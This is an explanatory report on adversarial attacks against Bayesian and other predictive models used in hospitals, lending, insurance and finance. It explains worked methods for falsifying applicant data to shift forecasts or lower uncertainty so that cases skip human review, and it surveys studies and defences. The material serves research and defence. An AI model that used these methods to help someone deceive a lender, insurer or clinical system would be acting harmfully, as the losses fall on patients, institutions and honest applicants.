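# Who Attacks Bayesian Predictions in Healthcare and Finance, and What They Gain

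## How uncertainty guides medical and financial decisions, and why that attracts attackers

A Bayesian predictive system is a statistical model that gives a forecast and an estimate of how uncertain that forecast is. Hospitals use these systems to choose drug doses, drug regulators use them to evaluate some clinical trials, and some insurers and investors use them to set prices and manage portfolios. These users act on the uncertainty as well as the forecast. For example, a doctor looks more closely at a scan when the model is uncertain about it, and a lender withholds a loan when the applicant's record contains too little information to judge. Anyone who can alter the model's input data may therefore be able to change what the doctor or lender does, and some people stand to gain from that.

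Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, mostly non-Bayesian models. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) observe that researchers have barely explored how well Bayesian models withstand them, although predictive uncertainty is critical in healthcare and finance.

### From prior to prediction

Suppose a hospital starts using a drug that gives some patients a rash. Reports from elsewhere suggest a rate of about one in five, and the hospital gives those reports the weight of ten patients, two with a rash and eight without. These counts define the prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible rash rates before any local data come in. The hospital then treats ten patients and sees one rash. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data, which in this simple model means adding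 the counts to get three rashes in twenty patients. (In standard notation, a Beta(2, 8) prior becomes a Beta(3, 17) posterior.) The posterior distribution has a mean of 15%, and its middle 95% runs from about 3% to 33%. That range is called a 95% credible interval because, according to the model, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

The ward cares less about the rate than about the next patients. For them it needs the posterior predictive distribution, which gives probabilities for new outcomes and averages over every rate that the posterior still allows:

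p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, γ) p(γ | D) dγ

Here y is the new outcome, x is whatever the hospital knows about the new case, D is the data so far and γ stands for the model's unknown parameters. In the example, the chance that none of the next ten patients gets a rash is about 27%. Treating 15% as the exact rate would give 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. The two figures differ only because the first allows for the rate not being 15%. Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the predictive distribution of y, measured by variance, interval width or entropy (which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely).

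Some of the spread would remain even if the hospital knew the rate exactly, because a patient with a 15% chance of a rash may or may not get one. This part is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate, and it shrinks as the hospital observes more patients. It makes up only about 5% of the predictive variance for one patient, but about 98% for the number of rashes among the next thousand, because individual luck averages out over many patients and leaves mostly the error in the rate. Banks and insurers hold thousands of similar contracts, so an error in the rate matters far more to them than the luck of one borrower.

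The split also limits what an attacker can do. In a Bayesian linear regression with known noise, the predictive variance at a point x is xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ². The noise term σ² is the same for every x, while the other term grows as x moves away from the training data. Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the variance at chosen points by altering x. They expected little success on a dataset of 1,000 observations, where nearly all the uncertainty was noise, so they cut it to ten. Most of the successful alterations then moved the point away from the training data, and a point that started well inside those data still resisted. Their reasoning assumes that noise is equal for everyone, and an attacker would have more room if the model treated some applicants as inherently noisier than others. Still, it suggests that models are easiest to manipulate where data are scarce, as with a rare disease or a first-time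 borrower.

### Which systems are Bayesian

A clear everyday example in hospitals is dosing software for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. According to a trial protocol in the EU Clinical Trials Register, the software's prior is a model of how bodies absorb and clear the drug, adjusted for the patient's weight, age and kidney function. Once the laboratory has measured the drug in the patient's blood, the software updates its estimates and calculates that patient's exposure.

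Hospitals use Bayesian dosing software widely but unevenly. In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a survey of 190 clinicians, 65% reported using such software in practice, mainly for vancomycin. Most respondents were pharmacists and most worked in academic hospitals, so the rate among all clinicians is probably lower. Sentara Healthcare, the US hospital group in *Safety and Feasibility Assessment of a Pharmacy-Driven AUC/MIC Vancomycin Dosing Protocol*, introduced Bayesian software in all its hospitals in January 2021, with pharmacists handling about 150 vancomycin consultations a day across 12 sites. *Evaluation of Real-World Vancomycin Dosing and Attainment of Therapeutic Drug Monitoring Targets* comes from a hospital that, like many others in the United States, does not use such software.

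Some drug trials rest their main conclusion on a posterior distribution, and the US regulator, the FDA, covers them in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). One was the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent *C. difficile* infection, whose analysis formally drew on an earlier, smaller trial. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. The guidance also covers shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on little data towards the group average. A trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide used shrinkage to compare regions of the world. The FDA describes the older frequentist methods, which work without a prior, as still more common.

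Finance has fewer systems that are openly called Bayesian. Insurers have long set some premiums with credibility formulas, which weigh a customer's own claims against those of the whole group. Actuaries can derive these formulas from Bayes' theorem. Asset managers use the Black–Litterman model, which treats the returns implied by market prices as the prior and the manager's own views as data. Ordinary credit scoring is usually not Bayesian. A typical scorecard is a logistic regression with one fixed weight for each item on the form.

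Under the internal ratings-based approach in the international Basel rules, a bank with its supervisor's approval may use its own risk estimates to calculate how much capital it must hold against its loans. *Credit Risk*, the version of the rules issued by the Canadian supervisor OSFI, lists the probability of default and the loss given default among those estimates. The BIS's Basel text requires these banks, with a narrow exception, to estimate default probabilities themselves. They may use Bayesian or other methods.

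Medical imaging mostly uses neural networks with one fixed set of weights, which usually report confidence as a softmax score, the share that the network assigns to its top answer. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Calculating this distribution exactly is infeasible for large networks, so engineers approximate it. They may switch off random parts of the network at prediction time and measure how much the answers vary (Monte Carlo dropout), or train several networks from different random starts and compare them (a deep ensemble). Some of the cases below involve models that are not Bayesian even in this loose sense. This report includes them because the attacker targeted an uncertainty estimate, or money that depended on a prediction.

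### How a decision uses uncertainty

The simplest use of uncertainty is as a threshold for referral. As Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) describe in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, users of a classifier often pick a confidence cut-off and abstain below it, either sending the case to an expert or giving no answer. Abstaining can greatly improve accuracy on the remaining cases. An image classifier in their paper made errors on about 5% of all pictures, but on only about 0.5% of the 80% for which its confidence was highest.

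The FDA writes the typical success criterion for a clinical trial as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. If c is 0.98, a posterior probability of 0.97 fails, even if the average effect looks large. Similarly, an agency that screens reports of side effects may raise an alert only when the lower end of a credible interval passes a cut-off, so that a few odd reports about a new drug do not trigger one.

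Lending shows the arithmetic most plainly. Take a lender that approves a loan automatically if

predicted loss + 1.645 × standard deviation < 10%.

The figure 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, 95% of which lies below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The rule therefore approves a loan when the model assigns at least a 95% probability to a loss rate below 10%. The standard deviation here measures uncertainty about the loss rate for borrowers like this one. The loss on a single loan varies far more, because the borrower either repays or does not. If an applicant has a predicted loss rate of 8% and a standard deviation of 2%, the bound is 11.3% and the file goes to a human reviewer. With the same predicted loss rate and a standard deviation of 1%, the bound is 9.6% and the lender approves the loan.

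The deviation only has to fall below about 1.2%. To get the same result by changing the forecast alone, the applicant would have to lower the predicted loss from 8% to 6.7%. The rule can also delay good customers. An applicant with a predicted loss of 5% and a deviation of 1% passes easily, but if something raises the deviation to 3.1%, the bound reaches 10.1% and the applicant has to wait for a review.

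A lender can also use the same bound to set credit limits. If the lender accepts a bad-case loss of $500 per customer, a bound of 11.3% allows a limit of about $4,400, and a bound of 9.6% allows about $5,200. A trader who uses the textbook mean-variance rule stakes an amount proportional to the expected return divided by the predictive variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the stake even if the expected return stays the same. The effect on bank capital is less mechanical. A default probability estimated from a handful of defaults is unreliable, so it is prudent to add a margin to it. A smaller margin lets the bank hold less capital, which costs it more than deposits do, so the bank saves money whether or not the data justify the smaller margin.

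### Why attack the uncertainty

Attackers have reasons to target the uncertainty estimate, even though changing the forecast would often be enough for them. The most practical reason is that the estimate decides whether a human reviews the case, and a human reviewer is often the part of the process most likely to notice an altered document or an odd scan. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an example from computer security. A commercial detector of fraudulent web pages sent the images it marked as uncertain to security analysts, and among 4,600 such images researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Those 100 were found because the detector had marked them as uncertain, and if the attackers had also been able to lower the uncertainty, analysts would have had no reason to open the files.

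Uncertainty estimates also attract attackers because a single estimate has no true value to check it against. If a model gives a borrower a 15% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the figure may still have been right. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, note that this makes it hard even to define a wrong estimate; the best one can ask is that higher uncertainty goes with more frequent errors. Auditors can test this only over many cases, by checking calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed rate of being right. Of all borrowers given a 15% chance of default, for example, roughly 15% should default. An attack on thousands of files would eventually spoil that match, but one altered file would not, and with loans the evidence may take years to arrive.

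Accuracy tests can miss damage to a classifier's confidence estimates. Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack that makes small changes to images so that a classifier becomes less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. If a change would alter the classifier's answer, the method shrinks the change and tries again. The error rate therefore stays the same, but the ranking of answers by confidence becomes unreliable. In one test, after the strongest version of the attack, about 20% of the classifier's most confident answers were wrong. Because the attack doesn't need to alter any answers, its changes can also be smaller than those of an ordinary attack, which makes them harder to detect.

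The same paper describes a hypothetical attacker who wants to bankrupt a lending company and steers it towards borrowers who will default. The company does not notice because it monitors its model's accuracy, which does not fall. An applicant who wants the money is a more likely attacker, since few people want a lender's loans to fail for the sake of it. The experiments also used photographs, not loan files, and the attack requires the attacker to know which of the model's answers are correct. Even so, checking accuracy alone does not test the confidence estimates on which the company's threshold depends. The company would also have to measure how often its most confident predictions turn out wrong.

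An attacker needs less knowledge to make a model uncertain about every input than to make it confident in its wrong predictions, which requires knowing which predictions are wrong. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a system that judges whether a patient's clinical data suffice for a diagnosis. An attacker who knows nothing about the disease or the right diagnosis could still make every patient's data look insufficient.

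### Describing an attacker

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, gain, knowledge, access and limits. Calling a predictive model vulnerable means little without one, because almost any model fails if an attacker can rewrite all its data.

An attacker's access depends first on timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has finished learning, as when an applicant misstates income on a form. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data from which the model learns, as when someone files invented reports about a drug. Neither attack requires mathematics. During the pandemic, people tried to get past the identity checks of the company ID.me and claim unemployment benefits by wearing masks or using deepfakes and pictures of others. NIST classes these attempts as evasion. The company counted more than 80,000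 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may know the design but not the exact weights, or have similar data and know which features the model uses. Researchers often study white-box attacks because they show the worst case. Outsiders rarely know that much about a hospital's or bank's model, but employees and the institution itself may.

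The usual limit on an attacker is a perturbation budget, the largest change they can make without expecting anyone to notice. It is written as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where x is the true input, x′ is the altered input and ε is the budget. This works well for images, where a tiny change to every pixel is invisible, but less well for loan applications. A small change to a date of birth may fail an identity check, while a large change to a self-reported figure may pass if nobody asks for proof.

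Some attackers try to change a single number, such as the predicted loss, while others try to reshape the whole predictive distribution. Researchers measure how close the result is to the attacker's target distribution with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Ledda and colleagues call an attack that lowers the reported uncertainty an overconfidence attack, and one that raises it an underconfidence attack.

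These terms describe what happens to a model. They leave out most of what a hospital manager or a bank supervisor would want to know. NIST sorts attackers' goals into breaking a system's availability, its integrity or its privacy, which says nothing about who profits. Yet profit separates a weak spot from a likely attack. It is hard to think of anyone who gains from a wrong vancomycin dose, for instance, so dosing software may be easy to mislead and still have no natural enemy. Asking the same seven questions of every case makes a billing scheme in a hospital comparable with a fake order on an exchange:

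1. Who attacks? It may be an outsider, but also a customer, an employee or the institution that runs the model.
2. What do they gain?
3. What can they change: one input, the training data, or the model itself?
4. What do they know about the model?
5. Which way do they push the uncertainty? In some cases they leave it alone, because the money depends on the forecast.
6. Who pays? The loss often falls on someone other than the owner of the model, such as a patient or a taxpayer.
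7. Is the evidence an incident, an experiment or an argument? An incident shows that somebody had both the motive and the means. An experiment shows that a method works under the researchers' conditions, which may include access that no real attacker has. An argument shows only that an attack would make sense for someone.

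## Applicants who alter the facts in their own file

Applicants usually supply some of the data used to decide their case, and they profit if the prediction favours them. Arce and colleagues describe a winery that reports the chemical measurements of its wine to a rating agency. The winery knows the true figures but declares slightly different ones, which it can do without breaking into any computer because the agency asks it for the numbers. The agency feeds the declared figures into a Bayesian neural network, which predicts the quality of the wine, and buyers pay according to that prediction.

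A loan applicant who states an income and a driver who tells an insurer how far she drives each year are in much the same position. Arce and colleagues tested neither case, so the lending and insurance examples below only illustrate the same mathematics.

### Moving the forecast

In the winery example a bottle is worth

g(x, y) = exp(y²/100) − c(x)

where x stands for the measurements, y is the quality score and c(x) is the cost of production. The exponential term makes the price climb steeply at the top of the scale, where buyers start to treat a wine as something special. With the true measurements the expected value is about 1.4. The winery would like it to be 3, so it looks for false measurements x′ that solve this problem:

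minimise the distance between E[g(x′, y)] and G*, subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

E is the expectation over the posterior predictive distribution, G* is the target (here 3), and ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker can replace g with many other quantities, such as a borrower's expected loss or the entropy of the prediction.

If the model is a linear regression, the attacker can solve the simplest version of this problem by hand. The prediction is xᵀμ, where μ lists the posterior mean of each field's coefficient. An attacker with a budget of ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖μ‖, and does so by altering every field in proportion to its coefficient. Suppose an applicant has a predicted loss of 8%, and the lender described earlier would approve the loan if the forecast fell to 6.7%. Suppose also that one standard deviation of extra income lowers the predicted loss by 1.2 percentage points,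 and one standard deviation of extra time in the current job lowers it by 0.5. Then ‖μ‖ is 1.3, so the smallest lie that lowers the forecast by 1.3 points has a length of 1. It adds 0.92 standard deviations to the stated income and 0.38 to the time in the job. If those standard deviations are $1,000 a month and 24 months, the applicant adds about $920 a month and nine months. With a budget of 0.5, the forecast would fall only to 7.35%, and the file would still go to a reviewer.

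A neural network has no such formula, because the effect of each field depends on the values of the others. Arce and colleagues therefore estimate the best direction by sampling:

1. Draw many sets of network weights γ from the posterior, and for each set draw a quality score y at the current false measurements x′.
2. Calculate g for every draw and take the average. This estimates the expected value at x′.
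3. With a fresh batch of draws, estimate how that expected value changes when each measurement changes a little.
4. Multiply this slope by twice the gap between the estimated value and the target.
5. Move x′ a small step in the direction that narrows the gap. If the total change now exceeds the budget, shrink it back to the limit. Then start again.

The slope comes from the formula

∇E[g(x′, y)] = E[∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) ∇log p(y | x′, γ)]

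A false measurement can change both the value of a given score, through the cost term, and the probability of each score. The part with the logarithm accounts for the change in probabilities. It gives the most weight to valuable scores whose probability rises fastest, so the search moves towards measurements that make high scores more likely. The search multiplies two estimates together, so each needs its own batch of draws. If both came from the same draws, their errors would be correlated and the product would be wrong on average.

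This search reached the target value of 3 with a budget of 0.5. A cruder attack, which calculates the gradient once and takes a single step, needed a larger budget and gave less stable results.

The target value of 3 is a little odd. If we ignore the cost term and the spread of the prediction, it requires a quality score of about 10.5, while the scores in the dataset run from 3 to 8. An agency whose software predicted a 10 would presumably look into it. A sensible winery would aim for 8, which corresponds to a value of about 1.9 and requires less falsification.

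The budget also permits measurements that an agency could easily reject. In one example with a budget of 0.3, the attack altered all eleven measurements and took the fourth from 0.006 to −0.127. The measurements seem to be on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case the declared figure is lower than that of any wine in the data. When Arce and colleagues instead limited the sum of the absolute changes, the attack altered only six measurements and put most of the change into two of them. This version suits an applicant who can falsify only a few fields. The agency can also use it to decide which measurements to take itself.

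### Reshaping the whole distribution

An attacker may care about the spread of the prediction as well as its centre. The attacker then picks a complete target distribution π_A(y) and solves

minimise KL( π_A(y) ‖ p(y | x′, D) ), subject to the same budget

This is the same as drawing outcomes from the target distribution and adjusting x′ until the model gives those outcomes the highest possible average log-probability. When both distributions are normal, the divergence is

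KL = ½ log(v/v_A) + (v_A + (m_A − m)²)/(2v) − ½

where m and v are the mean and variance that the model reports at x′, and m_A and v_A are the ones that the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants four times the current variance. If the mean is already right, the divergence is 0.81. An error of d in the mean adds d²/(2v), which can easily be much more.

Sampling is harder here, because the gradient contains a fraction with one average over the posterior on top and another below:

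−E_y [ E_γ ∇p(y | x′, γ) / E_γ p(y | x′, γ) ]

Putting sample averages in both places gives an answer that is wrong on average. Suppose half of the posterior draws give an outcome a probability of 0.1 and half give it 0.3. The true average is 0.2, and 1 divided by 0.2 is 5. An estimate from a single draw is 10 half of the time and 3.3 the other half, so it averages 6.7 instead of 5. Larger samples shrink this error but don't remove it.

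Arce and colleagues remove this bias with multilevel Monte Carlo. The method starts with an estimate from a few draws and adds corrections, each of which measures how much the estimate changes when the number of draws doubles. The series of corrections is infinite, so the algorithm picks a few levels at random, mostly ones that need few draws, and divides each result by the probability of picking that level. On average this equals the sum of the whole series. The average amount of computation stays finite as long as the algorithm picks the levels that need many draws rarely enough. If the probability of picking level ℓ is proportional to 2^(−1.5ℓ), for example, the average is only about 2.2 times the computation needed for the starting estimate. In a linear model whose exact gradients are known, the sampled gradients centred on those exact values.

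### How far an applicant can move the uncertainty

A model with a single field shows how much an applicant can change the predictive variance, xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ², by altering their file. Let x be the field's distance from the training average, let the slope have a posterior variance of 0.04, and let σ² be 1. At x = 0.5 the variance is 0.25 × 0.04 + 1, or 1.01. At x = 5 it is 25 × 0.04 + 1, or 2.0. To raise it to 4, the applicant would have to claim an x of about 8.7, which may be far from anyone in the data. An applicant who wants to look more predictable can change the variance even less, because no input takes it below σ².

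That floor doesn't protect the lender's approval rule. The standard deviation in that rule leaves out the individual borrower's luck, so only xᵀΛ⁻¹x counts. In the example, its square root is 0.2 times the distance from the average. If the loss rate is in percentage points, the standard deviation is 2 points for an applicant at x = 10 and 1 point for an applicant at x = 5. If both have a predicted loss of 8%, the lender sends the first to a reviewer and approves the second. An applicant can therefore avoid the review by reporting values closer to the average. Altering only one field would usually change the forecast too, but an applicant who can alter several fields can choose changes whose effects on the forecast cancel out.

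When fields are correlated, a file can be unusual even if each entry is normal. A high income and a low rent may each be common but rarely occur together, so a model can be uncertain about a file that contains both. Arce and colleagues report that a nearly perfect correlation between two inputs let their attack raise the variance even with 1,000 observations. But with the settings they describe, the increase must have been under 10%, so this weakness is worth checking for but not yet proven.

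Few applicants want to look uncertain, because the usual response is a review or a higher price. An insurance customer with a bad record may be an exception. Many credibility formulas take a weighted average of the customer's own claim rate and the group's. The customer's own rate gets a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of years on file and k is a constant. Suppose a driver makes a claim in 20% of years, her group averages 10%, and k is 5. With ten years on file, her expected claim rate is 16.7%. If she hides eight of those years, it falls to 12.9%, even if the remaining two were just as bad.

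The winery also gains slightly from uncertainty because its price formula curves upwards, though it gains far more from a better forecast. At a predicted quality of 6, doubling the standard deviation from 0.75 to 1.5 raises the expected value before costs from about 1.45 to 1.49.

### Tests on wine, buildings and house prices

Arce and colleagues tested both attacks on linear regression models for three public datasets, which cover the quality of 4,898 white wines, the heating load of 768 buildings and the median house values of California districts (20,640 records). For the attack on the forecast, the target was twice the average outcome. For the attack on the distribution, it was twice the original predicted mean and four times the original variance. Lower figures mean the attack came closer to its target.

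| Dataset | Distance from target forecast: no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | KL divergence from target distribution: no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The housing model looks by far the weakest mainly because its target was nearest. A budget of 0.2 moved the forecast about 1.9 units closer to the target for both wine and housing, in each dataset's own units. For wine, that is more than a third of the distance from the worst score to the best. The energy model's forecast moved about half as much. The attacks also made the forecasts much less accurate. The typical error on wine quality rose from 0.90 without an attack to 4.75 at a budget of 0.5.

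Most of the improvement in KL divergence probably comes from changing the mean, although Arce and colleagues read the results as evidence that the attack can manipulate uncertainty. If the forecast distributions are close to normal, a variance that is four times too small adds only 0.81 to the initial divergence. The rest, about 19 out of 20 for wine, comes from the distance between the means. In the housing results, the divergence stops falling at 0.82 and 0.89, about where it would stop if the attack had matched the mean and left the variance unchanged. With more than 20,000 housing records, there was little epistemic uncertainty for an attack to increase.

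The wine network gives better evidence. Arce and colleagues set a target of twice the mean and four times the variance for one wine, with a budget of 0.7. Both the predicted quality and its spread rose considerably, and the model's probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. A buyer who pays extra for wines above 7.5 would be nearly certain that this wine qualified. However, the result covers only one wine and a very small network, with three neurons in its hidden layer.

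### How much the applicant has to know

These results assume a white-box attacker, who knows the agency's model. A winery without that knowledge could build its own model, find false measurements that work on it and hope they also work on the agency's. Arce and colleagues tried this gray-box attack on the wine network with a target value of 3 and a budget of 0.5. An attacker who had the training data but guessed the wrong network design did almost as well as one who knew everything. The attack ended 0.73 away from the target with only a third of the data, and 0.43 away with only the seven most predictive of the eleven measurements.

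With only the seven least predictive measurements altered, the prediction ended 1.36 from the target. Arce and colleagues call this reasonably effective, but the unaltered prediction of 1.4 started only 1.6 away. Knowing which fields matter seems to help an attacker more than knowing how the network is built.

Gray-box attacks on the whole distribution also worked well on the wine data, except when the attacker had only the weakest measurements. In a separate test on artificial data, the attacker had to guess the prior and use a different sample from the same population. No attack in that test managed to quadruple the variance without moving the mean, at any budget. The results may differ because the wine attacks could succeed largely by moving the mean. An outsider who wants to change only the uncertainty probably needs to know the model well.

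Some fraudsters learn what data they need to generate to get a loan. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) repeats a 2015 Bloomberg story about a lender that scored people by how they used their phones. A scam artist used 30 SIM cards over several months to generate data and work out which patterns got a loan. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared, leaving the lender with the loss. The story doesn't specify what kind of model the lender used, but the same approach could have worked against any kind.

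Keeping the model secret makes such attacks harder, and Arce and colleagues list secrecy among their partial defences. But lenders can't always rely on secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues point out that EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

### What it costs to change a field

A single perturbation budget is a poor model for application forms, because some fields are much harder to change than others. An applicant needs a forged document to change an income that the lender checks against payslips, and can hardly change a repayment history held by a credit bureau.

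Björkegren and colleagues measured such costs in a field experiment in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. The design began in 2017, according to an earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). At the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a "digital credit" service, which typically scores applicants by their phone use. The researchers built an app that collected similar data on more than 1,000 indicators. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so they paid participants cash based on what the app predicted about them, such as a high income.

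The study assumes that people weigh the reward against the effort of changing their behaviour. If a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and a change of Δ takes effort worth ½cΔ² to the person, the best choice is to change the behaviour by β/c. To estimate c, the researchers paid participants for one randomly chosen behaviour at a time and compared their behaviour with that in weeks without such incentives. For example, some participants earned 12 shillings for every incoming call that week, up to a limit.

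The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates the cost c, in US cents per squared action, at about 0.035 for sending texts, 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving calls, which requires somebody else to ring. Ignoring differences between people, a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. The estimate for the share of time spent near the research centre's office is so high that the model predicts practically no response. People who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change their scores, so a rule based on these behaviours partly rewards technical skill.

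The researchers then used these costs to build "strategy-robust" rules. An ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour, while a strategy-robust rule picks those that will fit best after everyone has responded to them, so it tends to put less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake. In a simulation with one highly predictive but easily faked behaviour, the ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour made the error swing between about 1,500 and 4,200, because each new rule gave people a new way to cheat. The robust rule had an error of about 7 before and after people responded. The researchers chose the numbers to show how bad manipulation can get, so the size of the gap means little. The failure of retraining matters more because many companies rely on retraining.

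Real people did less damage. When the researchers told participants the exact formula, the performance of the standard rules fell by 23% and that of the robust rules by 9.3%. Both figures are fairly uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The effect depends on what the rule predicts. According to the estimated model, disclosure raises the typical error of the standard rule for predicting income from $3.57 to $3.88, while the robust rule stays at about $3.59. For predicting intelligence, disclosure makes almost no difference to either rule.

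Asking people hypothetical questions, which a lender might do instead of running an experiment, was a poor way to measure how hard each behavior is to change. The answers made texting look almost as hard to change as calling. Even so, for income, the estimated model suggests that a rule built on the survey answers would get about four-fifths of the benefit.

The experiment provides no evidence about uncertainty, because its rules were linear formulas that paid on a single prediction and were not Bayesian. The participants also took on no debt, and a loan that has to be repaid may tempt people less than a cash reward, or more if they never intend to repay. The study does show a kind of manipulation that is missing from the winery example. A laboratory could prove that the winery lied, but a participant who sends thirty extra texts has an accurate file. Checking it would find nothing wrong,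 even though the texts are no longer a good guide to the person's income.

### Building the attacker into the model

Björkegren and colleagues protect the prediction by working out in advance how applicants will respond to it. Adversarial risk analysis is a related approach in Bayesian statistics. The defender models the opponent's decision, assigns probabilities to the unknowns, such as what the opponent gains or knows, and uses them to calculate how likely each possible action is. Unlike standard game theory, this does not require each side to know the other's aims.

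Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, apply a similar idea to the evasion attacks of their earlier paper. They describe the attacker with an "adversarial channel", a distribution p(x′ | x, θ) that gives the probability that someone whose true data are x will submit x′ when the predictive model has parameters θ. The defender can use this distribution when a new case arrives or while training the model.

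When an application arrives, a defender can treat the true data as unknown and infer them from the submitted data. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants earn $4,000 a month and 40 earn $5,000. Loans to the lower earners lose 12% on average, and loans to the higher earners lose 5%. If 15 of the lower earners claim to earn $5,000, the lender receives 55 applications with that figure, of which only 73% are true. The predicted loss for all 55 is therefore 6.9% instead of 5%. The lender also can't tell which of these applicants are lying, which adds a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. Under the approval rule described earlier, the bound rises to about 12%, so all 55 applicants go to a reviewer instead of being approved automatically, including the 40 who told the truth.

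In practice, the method compares the submitted data with training records and weights each record by how likely a person with that record would be to submit those data. The simpler "offline" version gives equal weight to every set of parameters drawn from the posterior. The "online" version gives more weight to parameters that make the submitted data more likely.

A defender who uses the channel during training treats each training outcome as if it belonged to an altered version of the record, and averages over the alterations the channel allows. The resulting posterior already accounts for attacks, so prediction is as fast as usual. Standard adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst attack its designers can find, is the limiting case in which one attack is certain and only the single best set of parameters is used.

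Arce and colleagues tested the defences against four kinds of attack with a budget of 2, which is far larger than the budget in the winery example if the scales are comparable. The table gives the typical prediction error on honest data and under whichever attack did the most damage.

| Defence | Wine: honest | Wine: attacked | Energy: honest | Energy: attacked | Housing: honest | Housing: attacked |
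|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 | 0.31 | 3.82 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Training against a second network that learns to attack | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Working backwards on arrival (online) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

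On the wine data, training against a second network kept the error under attack below 1, while the undefended model's error passed 22 on a scale that runs from 3 to 8. But the wine scores have a standard deviation of just under 0.9, so always guessing the average would have done about as well as the best defence. At this attack strength, the defence prevents huge errors but preserves little of the information in the measurements.

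The predicted probabilities improved as well. Arce and colleagues measured them with the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what happened. Under the worst attack on the wine data, the undefended model's score rose from 1.16 to 317, while the score of the model trained against a second network rose from 1.22 to 1.40. On the energy data, the trained defences made the probabilities worse for honest inputs, with scores of 1.50 and 1.75 against 0.64 without a defence. A lender that approves loans according to predictive uncertainty would then be relying on worse probabilities for every honest applicant.

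Results were weakest on the housing data. Under three of the four attacks, the model trained on a mixture of attacks had a larger error than the model with no defence. Training against a second network cut the worst error from 0.76 to 0.46, but raised the error on honest data from 0.20 to 0.33. Standard adversarial training did so badly that better tuning might have helped it, so it is a doubtful baseline for judging the other methods.

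Computing time is a minor obstacle for data of this kind. Working backwards on arrival raised the time per wine from 0.63 to 3.39 milliseconds, using 100 training records and five draws from the posterior. For an image of a handwritten digit, the time rose from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds, so the method is much less practical for images. It also requires the defender to keep training records available at prediction time. The training-time defences added no measurable training time on the three tabular datasets and roughly doubled it on images.

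Choosing the channel is harder. Arce and colleagues used mathematical attacks that make a prediction as wrong as the attack budget allows. An applicant who wants a cheaper loan changes whatever is easy to change and stops once the lender approves it. The framework would allow a channel that models this behavior, with lies about expenses common and lies about repayment history rare. To build one, a lender would need cost estimates like those from Nairobi for the fields on its own form.

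## Medical image triage: making a model falsely sure or falsely unsure

A patient has far less control over a scan than the winery had over the measurements it declared, because the hospital makes the image and passes it to the model. An attacker has to change the file between the scanner and the software, which is harder than lying on a form. But one altered file can do more harm, since the model's confidence may decide whether a clinician looks at the scan at all.

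### How triage uses the uncertainty

In triage, software analyses every scan and a clinician checks those with high predictive uncertainty. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tried this on retinal photographs, using Monte Carlo dropout to find those where a network's diagnosis of diabetic eye disease was least certain. Britain's health service recommends that screening detect at least 85% of sick patients and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. The software met both standards once clinicians took over the most uncertain 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the network and dataset.

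Heart monitors produce even more data, sometimes for years. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, point out that clinicians can't analyse all these recordings one by one, and propose having software flag the abnormal or low-confidence ones. In another arrangement, the clinician makes every diagnosis and the software only advises. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that such software should advise only when its confidence is high, because the clinician has to check every suggestion and a confident mistake can bias the diagnosis.

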